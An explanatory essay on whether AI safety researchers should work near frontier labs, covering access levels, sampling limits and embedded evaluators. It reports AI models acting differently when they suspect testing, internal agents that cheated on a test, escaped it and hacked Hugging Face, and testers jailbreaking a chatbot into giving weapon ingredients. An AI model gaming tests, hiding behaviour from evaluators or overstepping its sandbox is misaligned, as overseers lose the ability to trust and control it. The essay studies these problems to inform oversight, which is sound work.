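# The case for placing AI safety work close to frontier labs and compute

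## What the argument claims, and where labs and safety researchers are

AI safety is the field of research and policy that tries to prevent serious harm from AI systems, whether from people misusing them or from systems acting against their developers' intentions. The field is small and concentrated in a few cities, above all in the San Francisco Bay Area, where several of the companies that build the most capable systems have their headquarters. Many people in the field think safety work belongs close to those companies, because that is where the models, the unwritten know-how, the jobs and the decisions are. By the same reasoning, if leading companies grow up in Hangzhou, Paris or Abu Dhabi, some of the safety work should go there too.

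A frontier developer, or frontier lab, is a company that trains AI models at or close to the highest capability of the day, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next piece of text. Its output depends on an enormous number of adjustable values, called weights. During training, the developer runs text through the model, measures how far its predictions miss, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. This takes weeks or months on thousands of specialised processors. People in the field call these processors, and the time on them, compute. Later rounds of training reward the model for answers that people rate highly or for completing tasks. Along the way, the developer saves copies of the partly trained model, called checkpoints.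 The end result is a file containing the final weights, and anyone who has the file can run, study or change the model.

Most frontier developers keep that file to themselves and sell use of the model through an app or a programming interface, where outsiders send requests and get back outputs. This is enough for plenty of safety work, including many evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do (such as whether it can find security holes in software) or how it tends to behave (such as whether it will mislead a user when it has something to gain). Other work needs more access. Interpretability researchers need a model's internal signals to work out which computations produce its behaviour, and someone who wants to know when in training a bad habit appeared needs the checkpoints. Developers also often use their newest models inside the company before the public can buy them,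 a practice known as internal deployment, and during that period only staff and invited guests can study them.

### The map in late 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic are both headquartered in San Francisco. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before it sold shares to the public, gives an address on Market Street. Google and Meta are further south, in Mountain View and Menlo Park. The safety organisations mostly settled across the bay in Berkeley. Berkeley is home to METR, which measures how long and difficult a task AI systems can complete on their own, as well as Redwood Research, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a University of California research centre and a large shared office called Constellation.

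Even "the Bay Area" covers two places. A forum post titled *PSA* places the rationalist community in Berkeley and Oakland. The rationalists are a social and intellectual network that grew up around the website LessWrong and overlaps heavily with AI safety. A commenter who had lived on both sides of the bay agreed that the most committed members live there, but added that the big AI companies are in San Francisco and that their employees know LessWrong too. The two groups live a short train ride apart, and many of them know each other.

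Headcounts are easier to find for the companies than for the safety field. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to its filing as reported in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026). OpenAI's figure is older and less certain. In March, Fortune (2026) relayed a Financial Times report, based on two unnamed sources, that OpenAI had about 4,500 staff and planned to have about 8,000 by the end of the year. Most of the new hires were planned for product development, engineering, research and sales, and the company had taken more office space in San Francisco for them. Both companies' totals include staff in other cities and don't separate out people who work on safety.

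The best published estimate of the safety field's size comes from *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, which counts about 600 technical and 500 non-technical staff worldwide. The organisations it lists are tiny by industry standards, with 31 people at METR, 19 at the evaluation group Apollo Research, and five in each of several university groups. Anthropic alone has added roughly four times the worldwide total since the end of 2024. The total is probably too low by now. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026) describes a researcher's attempt in the spring of 2026 to map every organisation in the field for MATS, a programme that trains new safety researchers. The mapping relied almost entirely on public information, with some headcounts estimated, and was done just before a large wave of new funding. Any total also depends on whom one counts inside the companies, where the line between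 safety research and ordinary research is often blurry.

These counts are by organisation, not by city, so a ranking of cities rests on the impressions of people who know the field. The forum post *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* lists San Francisco, Berkeley, London, Oxford and Washington as the places where most of the talent lives. It adds Boston, Toronto, New York, Singapore and Cambridge as honourable mentions.

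London is the strongest rival to the Bay Area. Google DeepMind has its headquarters there, and so does the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. Apollo Research started in London, and many smaller groups share an office there called LISA. American companies have also been expanding in Europe. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to triple international headcount, add offices following latest funding round* (2025) reported in September 2025 that Anthropic planned more than 100 hires in Dublin, London and Zurich, and that the Zurich office would support research. In July 2026, Nature's *A global capital for AI safety is emerging* (2026) placed that capital in the United Kingdom. This weakens the case for nearness less than it might seem to, because London has a frontier developer. Its rise fits the theory that safety work grows up around labs about as well as it fits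 the theory that a determined government can build a centre anywhere.

Washington is a clearer case, because it has the federal government but no frontier developer's headquarters. According to CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, the United States tests models through a centre in the Commerce Department and, since June 2026, through a classified benchmarking process. The American centre and the British institute are part of a wider group of government institutes. An older overview by CFG, a European think tank, found that most of them gave priority to testing models, setting standards and coordinating with one another. People who write or influence AI policy cluster in Washington to be near the government, as lobbyists do. Developers also send staff there for policy work, and Anthropic's jobs page, *Join our team*, lists Washington posts in national security policy and federal affairs.

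China's AI developers are spread across several cities, with no single counterpart to San Francisco. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, are in Hangzhou. Moonshot AI, Zhipu and ByteDance are in Beijing, MiniMax is in Shanghai and Tencent is in Shenzhen. China also has safety researchers, including a group at the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, but few of the people in the Western counts live near them. The main developer in Europe outside Britain is Mistral AI, in Paris. In the Gulf, Abu Dhabi and Riyadh have state-backed developers and very large plans for data centres. Neither Paris nor the Gulf has yet produced a model at the level of the leading American ones, so placing safety work there now to be near the frontier would be a bet that their developers will catch up.

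### The argument in six steps

Supporters usually give one or two of their reasons at a time, in passing. Put together, the reasons make an argument with four premises and two conclusions:

1. Useful safety work needs the newest models, and the compute to run and study them.
2. Much of the know-how about building and testing those models is unwritten, and passes between people who work together.
3. Researchers get more done when they live among many others in the same field.
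4. Jobs at the developers, and influence over what the developers decide, run through personal contact.
5. Therefore safety effort should sit near frontier developers.
6. Therefore, when frontier development moves or springs up somewhere new, safety effort should follow it.

Each of the four premises is plausible, but someone could believe all of them and still reject the conclusions, because the premises support being near different things. Premise 1 is about permission, since a developer can give a team in Edinburgh access to its models and refuse a team across the street. Premise 2 involves contact between people, but with whom and how much depends on how know-how is passed on. Premise 3 is about being near other researchers, and it would still be a reason for the safety researchers in Berkeley to stay together if every AI company left California. Premise 4 comes closest to what most people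 mean when they say that you have to be there.

Step 5 also relies on the unstated assumption that the benefits of being nearby outweigh the drawbacks. The Bay Area is expensive, and requiring people to work there excludes those who cannot move. People who live and work together may start to think alike. Those who depend on a company for access, friends or a future job may become less critical of it, which is known as capture.

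Step 6 is weaker still, because premise 3 counts against it. If researchers get more done when they are near other researchers, the first to move to a new city would lose that benefit. In Hangzhou or Abu Dhabi, they might also know nobody at the local developers and have no right to see their models. The move would be justified only if the new city offered enough on the other three premises to make up for the loss, or if enough people moved at once.

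### Three meanings of "near"

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "near", which people use for at least three situations. Geographic proximity means living and working in the same city or region as a frontier developer. Organisational proximity means working inside a developer, as an employee or as an outsider with access to its offices and systems. Network proximity means talking regularly with people who work at a developer, wherever one lives.

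The three kinds of proximity often go together. An Anthropic researcher who lives in San Francisco and spends weekends with friends from OpenAI has all three. But a person can easily have one without the others. An independent researcher in Berkeley who has no contract with any lab lives near the labs, but to study the latest model she buys the same subscription as a student in Nairobi. She may hear interesting things at parties, which counts as network proximity if it happens regularly, but it doesn't give her access to a model checkpoint.

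The UK AI Security Institute is based in London, some eight thousand kilometres from OpenAI and Anthropic, but it tests their models under agreements with the companies, in some cases before release. It had 30 staff when it announced a San Francisco office in 2024. The British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, explained that the office would tap into Silicon Valley's tech talent, BusinessCloud reported. An institute can therefore want to be near the labs for hiring while getting access to their models through agreements.

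Some people work for a lab without living near it. Anthropic lists some jobs as remote-friendly with travel required, including ones dealing with state governments in the Midwest and the South. Its fellowship for AI safety research is open to people who work remotely in the United States. Someone who holds such a post from Ohio has organisational proximity but no geographic proximity. Her access may still be limited, because companies restrict their most sensitive systems even among their own staff, and a person who handles relations with state legislatures does not need a model's weights.

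Network proximity can also outlast the other two. An engineer who leaves OpenAI and moves to Boston but still talks to old colleagues every week may know more about the company's plans than the researcher in Berkeley, even with no more access to its models.

Access is different from all three. It is one benefit that nearness might bring, but a formal agreement can bring it too, as the institute in London shows. The claim that "you have to be near the labs" may therefore hold for someone who wants a job but not for someone who wants to run tests.

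### The average researcher and the next one

Participants in the debate often overlook another, equally important distinction, between how good researchers' work is on average and how much one more researcher would add. Even if safety researchers near the labs do better work on average than researchers elsewhere, it doesn't follow that the next researcher should go there.

A small piece of algebra shows how. Suppose *n* researchers work in a hub and each produces *a(n)* on average, so that the hub as a whole produces *n × a(n)*. If one more person joins, the total goes up by roughly

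*a(n) + n × a′(n)*

where *a′(n)* is the change in everyone's average output when one person arrives. The first term is the newcomer's own work, if she is as good as the rest. The second is her effect on all the others. Say the hub has 500 people with an average output of 1. If her arrival raises the average by a mere thousandth, because she brings ideas and introductions, she adds 1.5 in all. If it lowers the average by a thousandth, because mentors and desks are short or because she repeats what others are already doing, she adds 0.5. The numbers are invented, but the shape of the result is general: in a big hub the newcomer's effect on other people can matter as much as her own work, and it can go either way. Hence the importance of evidence about clusters.

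For the move to be worthwhile, a researcher must add more at the hub than she would elsewhere. In a city with five safety researchers, a sixth may double the number of useful conversations, or may find nobody to learn from. For some people, the alternative to moving is staying in their present career, not doing safety work in another city, because their children are at school and their partner has a job.

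Comparing averages also overstates the hub's benefit. Ambitious people move to where they expect to do well, so some of Berkeley's apparent effect comes from who moves there. Separating the two would require tracking the same people before and after they move, or finding people who moved for reasons unrelated to their talent.

### Who has argued for it, and who against

Most of this debate took place in posts and comments on the websites LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most useful ways of doing good, and many of the people and much of the money in AI safety have come from it.) The older posts are a useful record of the reasons people gave, but they are out of date on where labs and researchers are and how well remote work goes.

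One of the fullest exchanges dates from 2020, when the pandemic had emptied the offices and MIRI was thinking of leaving Berkeley for the Toronto area or rural New Hampshire. *Location Discussion Takeaways*, a summary by a MIRI employee writing in a personal capacity, recommended that both MIRI and the rationalist community stay in the Bay Area. The main reasons given were that teams exchange ideas better face to face, staff can move between organisations without moving house, and founders meet each other by accident. Access to models had little to do with the recommendation. The post cites the revival of LessWrong, whose leader thought he would probably never have started if he had not known one of his collaborators socially. Nearness to the technology industry mattered mainly as a source of recruits and as a safety net, because a programmer who leaves a small non-profit in Berkeley can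 find another job without leaving town.

The post also contains the closest thing in the debate to a test of step 6. The writer and some housemates went through all the rationalists they knew and counted five who might follow MIRI to rural New Hampshire. The Bay Area community then had at least 400 people, by an estimate that multiplied about 38 group houses by five residents each and doubled the result. The exercise suggests that a cluster will not move just because one of its members does. But it is weak evidence about a move towards a new lab, because a few friends were guessing at other people's plans and New Hampshire had no AI company to attract anyone.

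If the community had to leave the United States, the post favored Oxford as the fallback, largely because the philosopher Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute was there. The institute closed in 2024. The post's more modest advice, to support secondary hubs such as Prague wherever the main one ended up, depended less on any single institution.

Owain Evans, an AI safety researcher, argued more directly from the presence of labs in a forum comment. He wrote that the Bay Area is probably the world's leading metropolitan area for research and development in AI capabilities, citing Google, OpenAI, Meta, start-ups founded by former Google researchers, Stanford and Berkeley. Anyone starting from scratch would therefore have good reason to put AI safety organisations there. This reasoning supports the Bay Area as a first location, but where to put the next person is a different question when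 the field already has hundreds of people there.

Some effective altruists argued that the American East Coast, with its universities and proximity to Washington, would be a better centre for their movement than the Bay Area, though they tended to make an exception for AI. Other critics pointed out that frontier research was never in one place, since DeepMind was in London from the beginning and the large companies spread their research over many sites. Critics also complained about the Bay Area's rents and its bubble. The standard reply was that a hub is valuable because everyone expects everyone else to be there, and that nobody can change that expectation by writing a post.

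*There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* makes the strongest case for spreading out, because it mostly concerns the next researcher to join the field. It proposes shared offices in cities such as Seattle and Montreal, which have plenty of technical workers but almost no safety community. These offices could house new organisations, independent researchers and remote staff of groups based elsewhere. The main beneficiaries would be people in mid-career, who cannot move as easily as recent graduates, even if they are convinced the work matters. The post also warns of groupthink, and observes that the British and Californian communities already have different priorities and benefit from arguing with each other. It acknowledges that hubs cost money, that few people are able to run them, and that an office is hard to fill in a city where the field does not yet exist. It also concedes that if the benefits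 of concentration are large enough, new hubs that draw people away from existing ones could do net harm, even while helping those who cannot move. Whether the benefits are that large is an empirical question that the post leaves open.

*Do you love Berkeley, or do you just love Lighthaven conferences?*, a 2026 post, is about friendship more than research. The author, who socialises around Boston, suspects that some visitors to Lighthaven, a conference venue in Berkeley, mistake a good weekend there for a reason to move. The author thinks a move can be worth it for someone whose own city has no rationalist community, but advises visitors to ask first where the people they enjoyed talking to live. This is also good advice for anyone who wants network proximity, because some of the people at a conference will have flown in from elsewhere.

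The debate over working at a lab is older and more bitter, and it is only about organisational proximity. Supporters think safety-minded employees can steer a company from within, while opponents think they mostly lend it talent and respectability. An opponent can live in San Francisco without contradiction, and some of the fiercest critics live a few miles from the labs' offices.

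## What outsiders can learn through remote model access

A remote safety researcher can study only what a developer's servers send her, which for most customers is text. The servers could also send the probabilities behind the text, the internal activations that produced it, or the results of an experiment that alters the model. The need for the newest models is therefore a reason to live near a developer only if the developer cannot or will not provide enough of this data remotely.

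### Three depths of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes levels of access to a model in terms borrowed from software testing. Black-box access lets a tester send prompts and read the replies. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internal signals, such as the probability it gave to each piece of text. White-box access lets the tester see all of the model's weights, activations (the numbers it computes on its way to an answer) and gradients (which show how the answer would shift if each of those numbers changed slightly). The tester can also train the model further (fine-tuning).

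Outsiders can prove that a model is able to do something dangerous from its replies alone, without looking inside it, though they can't prove that it is unable to this way. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how staff at the UK AI Security Institute asked a chatbot for the ingredients of an anthrax weapon. When it declined, they ran a program that sent it thousands of prompts until it gave them a list of materials and a recipe. The same team got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours.

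Failing to get a dangerous answer proves much less than getting one. The tester may have asked badly, or a filter may have blocked a request that the model itself would have answered. The tester also can't rely on the model's explanation of an answer, because such explanations often don't match the computation that produced the answer. Casper and colleagues point out that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black box without further assumptions.

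*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) gives black-box testing more credit. It treats this kind of access as the minimum for an informative audit, but also sees advantages in it: testers see how the real system behaves, can use the same test on any model however it works inside, and have less information to leak. The two positions are compatible. Testing the product is the right way to learn what customers can get out of it, but predicting what the model would do in a situation nobody has tried requires more than the model's replies.

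### How far sampling goes

Suppose a tester wants to rule out that a model misbehaves at a rate above *p*. If the true rate were *p* and her samples were independent, the chance of *n* clean replies in a row would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident, she needs that chance to be no more than 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

The approximation works for small *p*, because ln(1 − *p*) is then close to −*p* and ln 0.05 is close to −3. For a rate of one in 10,000, she needs about 30,000 clean replies. If one of them is bad, she needs about 47,000 samples in all, with no second failure, to make the same claim. For a rate of one in a million, she needs about three million clean replies.

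A behaviour that occurs in one in 10,000 conversations would appear 10,000 times a day on a service that handles 100 million conversations daily. A program can collect 30,000 short replies quickly, but if each sample is an AI agent working on a task for an hour, the test takes 30,000 hours of running time. To finish within a week, the tester would have to run about 180 copies around the clock. Developers' limits on how fast customers can send requests may rule this out, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*.

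The formula also assumes that her prompts resemble the ones the model will meet in use, but attackers don't choose their prompts at random. A backdoor, meaning a hidden phrase that triggers bad behaviour, could go undetected through 30,000 random prompts or 30 million, because none of them would contain the phrase. And if the model behaves better when a situation looks like a test, the clean replies only show how it behaves in tests.

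### What token probabilities add

A language model gives probabilities to tokens, each of which is a word or part of a word. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a dangerous reply is ten tokens long and the model gives each token in turn a 40% chance, the whole reply has a chance of 0.4¹⁰, or about one in 10,000. A tester who sees only replies would need tens of thousands of attempts to measure that. If the interface returns probabilities for text she supplies, she can get the figure from a single request.

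Calculating a reply's probability directly takes far less work than sampling when the reply is short and fixed, such as "yes" or a particular command. It helps much less with a behaviour like helping a user break into a network, which could take more forms than anyone could list. Many models also write out a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning before the answer, and the probability of the final answer depends on that reasoning. The tester therefore still has to sample, though she may need fewer samples.

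The figure also holds only for the prompt she sent. She can learn from token probabilities that a bad reply to this prompt is very unlikely, but not why it is unlikely or which other prompt would make it likely. The model may lack the ability, or safety training may have taught it to hold back. The difference matters a great deal if someone later steals the weights or trains it to stop holding back.

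### What the inside of a model can show

White-box access lets a tester search for attacks with less guessing, because gradients show her which changes to an input would push the model towards a harmful reply. She can then build an attack step by step. This is harder with text than with images, because a word cannot change by a tiny amount, but she can get round the problem by altering the model's activations directly. If the model still behaves well when she pushes its internal state towards bad behaviour, she has better evidence of how it will act in the worst case than any list of failed attack prompts could provide.

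Access to a model's activations can help outsiders study what it represents internally. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A tester might worry that a model gives conservatives and liberals different answers. She can collect examples in which the answers don't differ, but that is all she can do with the replies alone. Access to activations also lets her train a small classifier to guess the user's politics from the model's internal state. If the classifier fails, the model is less likely to be adjusting its answers to the user's politics, though a better classifier might have succeeded.

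Fine-tuning tests whether safety training removed an ability or only hid it. Researchers have almost entirely undone the safety training of large language models by fine-tuning them on a small number of harmful examples, so a model that refuses all dangerous requests may still answer them after a short training run.

The most pressing reason to look inside a model is evaluation awareness, where a model distinguishes tests from real use and behaves differently in the two. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026), published in May with the auditing organisation AVERI, bases its argument on this problem. In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo edited the chain of thought of the model o3. Removing passages in which o3 reasoned that it might be in a test raised its rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, while inserting such passages lowered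 the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%.

That experiment required the ability to rewrite the model's reasoning, which ordinary customers don't have, but it didn't require access to activations. The case for that access comes from Anthropic's own tests of its Mythos Preview model. The model said it suspected it was being tested at a rate of 0.8%, while probes of its activations found unspoken signs of that suspicion at a rate of 6.5%. Using another technique, which turns activations into readable explanations, Anthropic found such signs 16% of the time in cases where the model never mentioned the suspicion.

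Apollo Research concludes that evaluators should assume evaluation awareness is always present and always affects the results of black-box tests. The figures don't fully support this, since they come from a few models and vary widely with the method. Apollo is also in the business of testing models and would benefit from the access it recommends. But most of its numbers come from developers or from work done with them, and an outsider who sees only replies cannot tell which of her own results are affected. She probably needs deeper access to do this part of the job properly.

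### Information and time

Two testers with the same access to a model can reach very different conclusions if one knows how the developer trained it and has a month to test it instead of a few days. Charnock and colleagues therefore rate access on three dimensions (access to the model, information about it, and time) and combine them into three levels.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
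|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Replies and raw chain of thought; checkpoints; versions without safety training; filters switched on or off | Broad outline of the training data; standing instructions to the model; brief assurances about internal tests; description of the safeguards | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | AL1, plus token probabilities, control of sampling, fine-tuning on the tester's data and the filters' responses | AL1, plus methods of the internal tests and non-public settings | At least 20 business days |
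| AL3 | AL2, plus activations, gradients, fine-tuning towards any objective and full access to the filters | AL2, plus a detailed breakdown of the training data and full internal test reports | More than 20 business days |

The levels don't match the older terms exactly. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box access, while Charnock and colleagues classify ordinary fine-tuning, in which the tester supplies only examples, as grey-box. More importantly, even AL1 gives far more access than a subscription, which doesn't let a customer switch off the filters or get a version of the model that never learned to refuse.

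Invited evaluators don't always get AL1 either. Apollo and the UK institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before Anthropic released it in 2025. In that time, testers can run the tools they already have, but they can't easily design a new test, fix its faults and run it again. The information evaluators receive can be just as limited. METR, the Berkeley evaluation group, once had to settle for an assurance from OpenAI that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results.

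More of one dimension of access can partly make up for less of another. For instance, token probabilities let a tester reach a firm result from fewer samples when time is short. But full training records are of little use to a tester who has no time to read them, and a backdoor is very hard to find from a model's replies, even for a tester who has every reply.

Charnock and colleagues think companies could offer AL2 today. OpenAI has previously let outsiders fine-tune models on their own data and see token probabilities. As of January 2026, there was no public record of an outside evaluator trying AL3's white-box methods on a closed model, though companies may have allowed more in private.

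### Deep access without handing over the weights

None of these techniques requires the tester to hold the weights. To study activations, she could send a prompt and a list of the internal values she wants, and the developer's server would run the model and return the numbers. For fine-tuning, she could upload training examples, and the server would train a copy of the model and let her question it. OpenAI already offered this kind of fine-tuning for GPT-3.5. Casper and colleagues describe a more general version, "de facto white-box" access, in which she can run any procedure on the model but cannot copy its parameters. In one design, she develops her tests on a mock model that she can inspect completely, and the developer then runs them on the real one.

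It is hard to decide which results are safe to send back to the tester. A small sample of the weights might reveal almost nothing, while the products of weights and activations, which seem safer to share, could let someone reconstruct the parameters. The developer would need a way to object to a request, and someone other than the developer would need to rule on the objection. Building a secure interface that is flexible enough for serious testing remains an open research problem.

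A secure enclave is a sealed part of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read. The developer loads the model, the evaluator loads the tests, and only the results that both have agreed on come out. This protects the model and also hides the tests from the developer, which could otherwise train the model to pass them. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method, would let a developer prove that a result came from a particular computation without revealing the computation. Both tools are still hard to use with very large models, according to Charnock and colleagues, and enclaves need every party to be online at the same time.

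If remote tools fall short, a developer can bring evaluators into a secure room on its own premises, and then distance matters again.

### Why developers say no

Some of the developers' reasons for refusing access are sound. A version of a model without safety training would help a malicious evaluator, or a thief who broke into an honest evaluator's computer, carry out a cyberattack. Notes on how to get past a company's filters are useful to the people the filters are meant to stop. An evaluator who works for several companies may unintentionally pass know-how from one to another.

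Even token probabilities can reveal a basic fact about a model's design. A model computes a score for each possible next token, and there may be 100,000 or more of them, from a much shorter list of internal numbers. Someone who collects enough of these scores can use linear algebra to work out the length of that list, which the developer may want to keep secret.

Access also takes staff time. Engineers have to build the interface, monitor it and answer the evaluators' questions, often in the busy weeks before a release. A month of testing may delay the release, or the developer may keep changing the model during that time, so that the evaluators test a version nobody will use.

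The fear of leaks is a better argument for safeguards than for refusing auditors access. Companies in other industries let auditors see confidential material under non-disclosure agreements, with temporary accounts and a record of everything they open. Casper and colleagues add that a developer's own employees may be more likely than auditors to pass secrets to competitors, because competitors constantly try to hire them. But safeguards cost money, and a developer gains little by paying for them while access is voluntary.

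### A London institute and its San Francisco office

The UK AI Security Institute shows how much an outsider can learn remotely. It evaluated 16 models in its first year (Ilott and Leung, *Our First Year*), and its total has since passed 30 (Beaumont, 2025, *Our 2025 year in review*). When Anthropic held back its Mythos model in April 2026, fearing people would use it to attack computer networks, the institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing. The institute released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. OpenAI and Anthropic have also given the institute and its American counterpart several versions of their safety filters, along with the filters' scores and lists of known weaknesses.

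Access on this scale seems to result from being an organisation that a developer has reason to deal with. The British institute has about 100 staff, £360 million of government money and close links to the intelligence services, and it can tell a company things about its model that the company did not know. Distance cannot explain the pattern, because Canada has a similar institute much nearer to San Francisco that did not get access to Mythos.

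Personal contact may have helped to create that standing. The institute grew out of a 2023 meeting between the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some of its staff came from AI companies, and its co-founder Ian Hogarth was an early investor in Anthropic, although he sold his stake after joining. The institute is therefore better connected to the American labs than its distance from them suggests. Being in the same city may also help with closer collaboration. In late 2025 the institute began a research partnership with Google DeepMind, which is also based in London, that includes shared data and joint publications. But it also deepened its work with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere that year, so this partnership is weak evidence that being nearby helps.

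Besides hiring, which the technology secretary stressed, the AI Security Institute's *Announcing our San Francisco office* (May 2024) gave two reasons for the move: to work with the American institute and to engage with the wider research community. It did not mention access to models. ITPro's *UK to host AI Safety Summit in San Francisco*, however, described the aim as getting closer to companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

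The office's fate is unclear. It was due to open in the summer of 2024, but Britain changed government that July. In August, Coulter reported for Reuters that ministers were considering scrapping it, citing one source close to the department responsible. ITPro wrote soon afterwards that the office had already opened. AEI's *The UK's AI Policy Pivot* said that the Labour leadership would no longer contribute significantly to it. The AI Security Institute's reviews of 2024 and 2025 do not mention the office. The institute's recent advertisements are for jobs in London, including *Misuse Red Team*, which was open to applicants until 30 September 2026. In another notice, the institute asks staff to live in the UK and come to the Whitehall office at least three days a week, and offers them access to several frontier models before release. The government probably dropped the plan or let it shrink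 to very little, but the institute went on testing more models.

The institute's access still has gaps that an office near the labs would not have filled. The New York Times reported that it receives no information about how companies train their leading models and has no regulatory power. In 2024 the government planned to give it a basis in law. In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and hacked the AI hosting company Hugging Face, the chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee was still asking whether voluntary commitments were enough, in a letter published as *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). A company could stop sharing its models with the institute without breaking any law, though it would damage a useful relationship.

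### Legal rights of access in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and a voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. Developers who sign the code must give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. For most evaluations, 20 business days counts as appropriate, about four times as long as evaluators got for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

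The Code is less exact about depth. It allows for "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" methods, but doesn't specify which kinds of access belong under each. Charnock and colleagues match these terms to their three levels, with AL1 as the minimum, though their reading has no legal force. The Code is more specific about evaluation teams inside a company, which should get access to chains of thought, activations and gradients as appropriate. Apollo Research wants outsiders to have the same access as these teams unless the developer can show that they don't need it. It also wants official guidelines to treat activations as part of the state of the art for tests of whether people could lose control of a model, whereas in January Charnock and colleagues still placed activations beyond the state of the art.

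Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Under Article 92, it may evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so when the developer has not supplied enough information or when the Commission needs to investigate a serious risk. It may demand access through a programming interface or other technical means, including the source code, and it can fine a developer that refuses. The experts could do much of this work from Brussels. But only the Commission and the people it appoints have this right, so a university group that wants to study the same model still has to ask the developer, whether the group is in Paris or Berkeley.

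## Evaluators who work inside the companies

In October 2026, six employees of METR, the Berkeley evaluation group, received Anthropic laptops and workspace in Anthropic's offices. They still work for METR, but they can see roughly what Anthropic's own risk staff can see. People in the field call them embedded evaluators, meaning outside assessors who work within a developer's premises and systems for a period. OpenAI announced its own programme in November. This is as close as a safety researcher can get to a lab without taking a job there, so these programmes are a good case for examining what working on site adds to having the information.

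### Why tests before release were not enough

Outside testing of frontier models developed around product launches. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 it arranged tests of deception, hacking and long unsupervised tasks, among other things. In January 2025, METR argued that models can be dangerous before customers get them, and that testing before release is therefore an inadequate way to manage the risk.

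Internal OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A company's best internal models can be well ahead of the ones it sells. The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that between July and October 2026 Anthropic finished training three models that it had not released by early November. An evaluator who waits for the launch misses the period when a model is deployed only internally.

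Visiting evaluators also depend on what a company chooses to show them. Companies participating in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* could withdraw at any time for any reason, and could remove any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a removal only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the Hugging Face attack began as a two-day visit to OpenAI. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, it grew to six days over three visits, and the researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps.

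Evaluation awareness, when a model suspects it is being tested, gives evaluators another reason to work inside the companies. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) put the rate at 1–2% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for some experimental models trained by reinforcement learning. Because these are different models, the figures don't show a clear trend. But if a model behaves well because it suspects a test, one remedy is to examine the developer's records of what it did when nobody was testing it.

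### What needs a desk and what needs only information

Apollo Research has argued for outside reviews of training runs. A developer may claim that its training did not produce a scheming model, meaning one that covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend, but be unable to publish the evidence without revealing secrets. An outside reviewer could read the secret records and publish only the verdict. Apollo also thinks investigating scheming takes skills that building models does not, so one group of specialists could serve several developers. It adds that this works only if such reviews become normal practice rather than a one-off arrangement with a single cooperative company.

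Neither reason requires evaluators to work inside a company. The first requires that the reviewer have access to the records and the public's trust. The second even counts against working inside, because a specialist who spends four months in one company's offices is of little use to the others. Reuters reported that the measures under discussion last autumn included a ban on working at a second lab while embedded at the first.

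Apollo's plan for OpenAI gives a better idea of what the work involves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims that Apollo will assess:

1. Training did not reward subversion, meaning covert work against the developer's intentions.
2. Strong tests do not bring subversion out.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

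To check the first claim, Apollo needs training data, checkpoints and a record of the changes OpenAI made during training. For the second, it needs a model, some tests and compute. For the third, it needs logs of what models did for OpenAI's staff, and for the fourth, it needs the models' raw reasoning and the output of the monitoring systems. All of this is either data or the use of a model, so a secure interface could in principle provide it to Apollo in London. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) examine the technical safeguards that deep remote evaluation would need.

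A company may not want logs of internal use to leave its own machines, because they are likely to contain source code and unreleased work. It may feel safer if evaluators read them on its laptops and in its offices. But evaluators also need to keep some of their test questions private, or the tests lose their value, as Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*. That is harder on a computer that belongs to the company being tested.

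Working inside a company helps evaluators most with questions they don't yet know to ask. Apollo concedes that developers know far more about their own training runs than an outsider could feasibly learn. Suppose a monitoring system was off for a week in August. No evaluator would think to request records of the outage, but an engineer might mention it over lunch. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees "help you find your blind spots".

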